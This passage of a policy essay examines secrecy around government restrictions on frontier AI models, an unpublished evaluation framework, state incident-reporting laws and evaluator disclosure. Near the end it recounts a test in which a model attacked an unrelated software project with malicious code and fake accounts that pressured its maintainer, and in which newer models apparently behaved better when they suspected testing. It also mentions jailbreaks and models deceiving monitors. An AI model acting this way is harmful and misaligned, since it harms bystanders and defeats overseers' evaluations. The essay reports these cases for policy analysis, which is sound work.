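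A possible jailbreak is by itself a weak reason for the decision, because people keep finding jailbreaks for all kinds of models. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know how much dangerous help the jailbreak unlocked, whether it also worked on rival models, and what Anthropic had to fix before the government relented. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and reports that it was apparently prompted by a report from Amazon and wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

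A clear explanation was more important because the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer found it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. If the action was legitimate, publishing the grounds for it would have been the easiest way to show that.

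*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the directive came three days after Fable 5's launch. It describes a wider shift in which decisions about who may use these models move from open politics to national security. Some of that shift is unavoidable if the models can break into well-protected systems. But the withdrawal also cut off ordinary customers, who had no way to find out whether it was justified.

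### Was the limit on GPT-5.6 voluntary?

OpenAI announced its limited launch two weeks after the action against Anthropic. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad release. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every developer, and thinks OpenAI cooperated with that in mind.

The evidence for this is circumstantial, because a careful developer might agree to a 12-day delay for a model with strong hacking abilities even if nobody had threatened it. Outsiders could judge better if the government published how often it asks for delays, how often companies refuse, and what happens to the companies that refuse.

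In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis, Conner (2026), who also wrote the think tank's article, calls the result a de facto licensing system. In one respect it is worse for companies than formal licensing, because a company that receives an informal request has no known standard or deadline, no right to reasons for a refusal and no appeal, all of which a licence applicant normally has. Its customers and competitors also can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike.

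### A framework that few people have read

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on August 4 the administration reviewed its finished framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and decided not to publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from leaks. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state of the art", and it leaves out open models, which is odd if the aim is to find dangerous abilities before release, since anyone can download an open model and no developer can withdraw it.

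Even the companies involved have an incomplete record. Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026) reported that they saw a draft and sent back changes, but were essentially relying on memory by that month. The same report found that the framework has no process for companies to publicly disclose real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. The July breach was such an incident, and it happened while officials were still working on the framework.

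Secrecy also makes a voluntary scheme harder to join. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports industry concern that firms left out of the briefings won't opt in because they know too little about the terms. Officials had nevertheless told companies they planned a public event to promote the framework.

By mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to its text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute could lose early access to American models, and the public could lose one of its few sources of official test results.

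In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued four federal agencies over it. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*, the group argues that officials have shared "almost no details" of how the framework works, who takes part, how they select companies, or the legal authority for the reviews.

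### The case for secrecy

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House declined to comment on its plan to keep the framework private. Some possible reasons are in the order, which provides for a classified benchmark and nondisclosure terms that protect developers' intellectual property.

The case for a classified benchmark is strong. A test of whether a model can break into a power company might use real, unrepaired flaws, and publishing the test would expose them. A list of the tasks would also reveal what the NSA worries about most, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on those tasks. Publishing even the exact pass mark carries some risk, because a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could aim just below it.

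Governments also need to keep developers' trust. If a company gives the government an unreleased model and the company's secrets leak to a rival, it won't volunteer the next model. The government would then know less than it does now, and would probably learn about dangerous abilities only when everyone else does.

These reasons for secrecy apply to the contents of the tests and the companies' secrets, but not to the rules. The administration could publish who decides, how long a review can take, what kinds of ability trigger one, and how a company can challenge the outcome. Learner drivers similarly know what the examiner will mark and how to appeal, even though they don't know the route. OpenAI's published description of a "Critical" hacking ability shows that a threshold can be fairly specific without revealing any test questions.

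The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the secret framework because it violates the rule of law. Cato and the Center for American Progress agree on little else about regulation. The objection is convincing for the rules and for decisions that restrict a product, because people can't follow or challenge a rule they can't read. It is weaker for tests that don't lead to a restriction.

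### What state agencies must publish and may share

State governments have clearer duties, although they are light. The table compares the rules for California's Office of Emergency Services, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, with those for New York's new AI office in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). The New York rules take effect in January 2027.

| | California | New York |
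|---|---|---|
| First yearly report | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Contents | Combined information on the incidents the office reviewed, without names | The same, plus other relevant safety information, new developments and any recommended changes to the law |
| Readers named in the law | The legislature and the governor | The governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees in each chamber's area of technology or science |
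| Incident reports may go to | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion |
| Summaries of risk from internal use may go to | Nobody named; the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion |

Both states must leave out of their reports anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and anything another law forbids them to release. Each exclusion is sensible, but because so few companies build frontier models, the exclusions together could remove nearly everything useful from a report. Suppose California reviews two incidents in a year, the theft of one model and the escape of another from a test. Almost any useful detail about the escape would identify the company,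 so the office might write only that it reviewed two incidents and neither caused a death.

A report of zero incidents would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing happened, that companies read the law narrowly, or that the office decided the events it heard about didn't qualify. Californians know how the office applied the law to the July breach because one of its deputy directors told an Assembly hearing. The yearly report would be far more useful if it also gave the number of notices received, the number rejected and the reasons. It should cover the summaries of internal risk in the same way, since SB 53 doesn't require the office to disclose how many it received or whether it asked any follow-up questions.

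### Why some laws limit sharing

California has reason to restrict summaries of internal risk more tightly than incident reports. The summaries may describe what an unreleased model can do and where the company's protection is weak, and each extra copy makes theft easier. A document shared with another government may also come under a different public records law. New York exempts shared reports from its own records law, but it can't exempt them from Ohio's or the federal government's.

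Arnold and Llerena think the restriction defeats the purpose of collecting the summaries. Assessments of unreleased models may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, and states often lack the expertise and the authority to respond to it. A summary showing that a model had learned to deceive its monitors would be much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They propose sharing such material with federal bodies and close allies, and point out that European law already allows the EU to share it with other countries under confidentiality agreements.

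They have the better argument, because the company does the expensive work before it sends a summary. The risk of theft is a reason to choose recipients carefully and to record who reads what. A blanket limit also protects the state agency from criticism, since nobody else can see whether it missed something.

New York may already have a way to share confidential reports with other states. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states do this through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's AI office is well placed to try it because it is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The law also lets the office share summaries as well as incident reports. States already exchange information on cyber threats through a national centre, which is a precedent for this kind of sharing,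 and Cal OES sponsors free membership for California's public bodies.

A platform would let states exchange documents safely, but California still couldn't share the summaries that its law confines to one office, and a small state would still need someone able to understand them. The states could start with New York's incident reports and a short list of named officials, and add the summaries once they had agreed how to protect them.

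New York is also building the capacity to use the information it receives. Its Department of Financial Services has opened registration for large developers, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers will share the running costs of the department's new AI office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office will publish a list of registered developers, and it could add its own staff numbers and average response time to that page at almost no cost.

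### What an official test report should contain

Government testers have thought about what to publish. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute listed what evaluators should share, and what they shouldn't, among the field's open questions. An international network of government testing bodies then took up several of these questions. Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is its answer to that one, and its starting point is to publish as much as possible. At a minimum, evaluators should report:

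- why they ran the test, and which uses of the model it is meant to inform;
- what they measured, how, and why they chose that method;
- which version of the model they tested, and its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results;
- any conflicts of interest.

Evaluators should withhold dangerous test material, methods that got past safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training models on them. They can still explain how they wrote and checked the secret questions, and give harmless made-up examples. The institute gives the public enough information to understand the result, shares sensitive details under controls with trusted bodies such as other governments, and gives the developer a full account of any weakness so that the developer can fix it.

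Much of this guidance resembles STREAM, the checklist for companies' reports on chemical and biological tests, but the guidance covers every kind of test and evaluator. The item on conflicts of interest is especially awkward for governments, which may buy a developer's products, be in court with it or want its data centres built in their country. Under this guidance, a US report on Mythos 5 should have mentioned the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

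The guidance binds nobody, and it stops at the test. Many evaluators have no say in a release, so it makes sense that they needn't explain one. A government that can restrict a model has to add what it decided and why. In an invented example, the core of such a report could be this short:

> We tested this model without its refusal training for 20 working days in May. It completed 41 of 60 hacking tasks (68%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 80%). We found two ways around its filter and asked the developer to delay release until it had fixed them. The developer fixed them on June 9, and neither method worked when we tried again. We have withheld the tasks and both methods. The government is a customer of this developer.

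An attacker would gain very little from that paragraph, but a customer, a rival company or a member of Congress could learn from it what the government had asked for, how good its evidence was and how the matter ended.

### When a government's own test goes wrong

Governments also create risks when they test models. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

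In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, which reported that the incident caused no harm. The institute had replayed the scenario to find out why the model behaved as it did. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

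This is a good example of a government body answering for its own conduct. The institute disclosed an event that embarrassed it, described the conditions, and published a result that made the behaviour look worse. Anthropic released its own assessment in the same month and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", so readers had two accounts to compare. But neither account was independent, because the institute had run the test and Anthropic had built the model.

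Most of the institute's research concerned the model. Questions about the institute's own conduct matter just as much for preventing a repeat: who approved the internet connection, how long the attack ran before anyone noticed, when the institute told the maintainer, and what it now does differently. An outside reviewer could ask the institute these questions, much as METR and Redwood Research examined the breach at OpenAI, ideally with permission to judge the safeguards as well.

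No American state law would have made the institute report any of this. The incident duties in California, New York and Illinois fall on developers, and the laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. A US agency that lost control of a model during a lawful test would therefore not have to report it under these laws. Agencies that test models without safeguards should have to report the same kinds of escapes and attacks that companies do, to a body other than themselves.

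### National security and the risk of abuse

A government that can hold back a model in secret can favour its friends. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" but refuses the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president who blocks one company's model but allows one from a rival he has invested in. The think tank opposes the current president on most things, but the danger doesn't depend on who is president. Under the present rules, the public might never find out about such favouritism.

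The think tank wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A statute would also help with developers' trust. While testing is voluntary, a company may refuse further tests if an agency publishes an unflattering result. If the law required every frontier developer to take part, none could refuse testing to avoid publicity, and companies would know in advance what officials could reveal.

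Delaying the more detailed disclosures can resolve much of the remaining conflict with national security. When the government restricts a model, the law could require it to state within a week which model it is, what legal power it used and what kind of danger it sees. A fuller report could follow after 90 days, and only a court and the relevant committees of Congress would receive the classified evidence. For the order of June 12, that report would have been due on September 10. By then the two models had been back in use for ten weeks, so a general description of the jailbreak would have given attackers little help.

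Officials will sometimes need longer, for example if a software flaw affects thousands of hospitals and repairs are slow. But the agency asking for more time may also be the one that made a mistake. It should have to persuade a judge that publication would still be dangerous, and the judge should set a new date.
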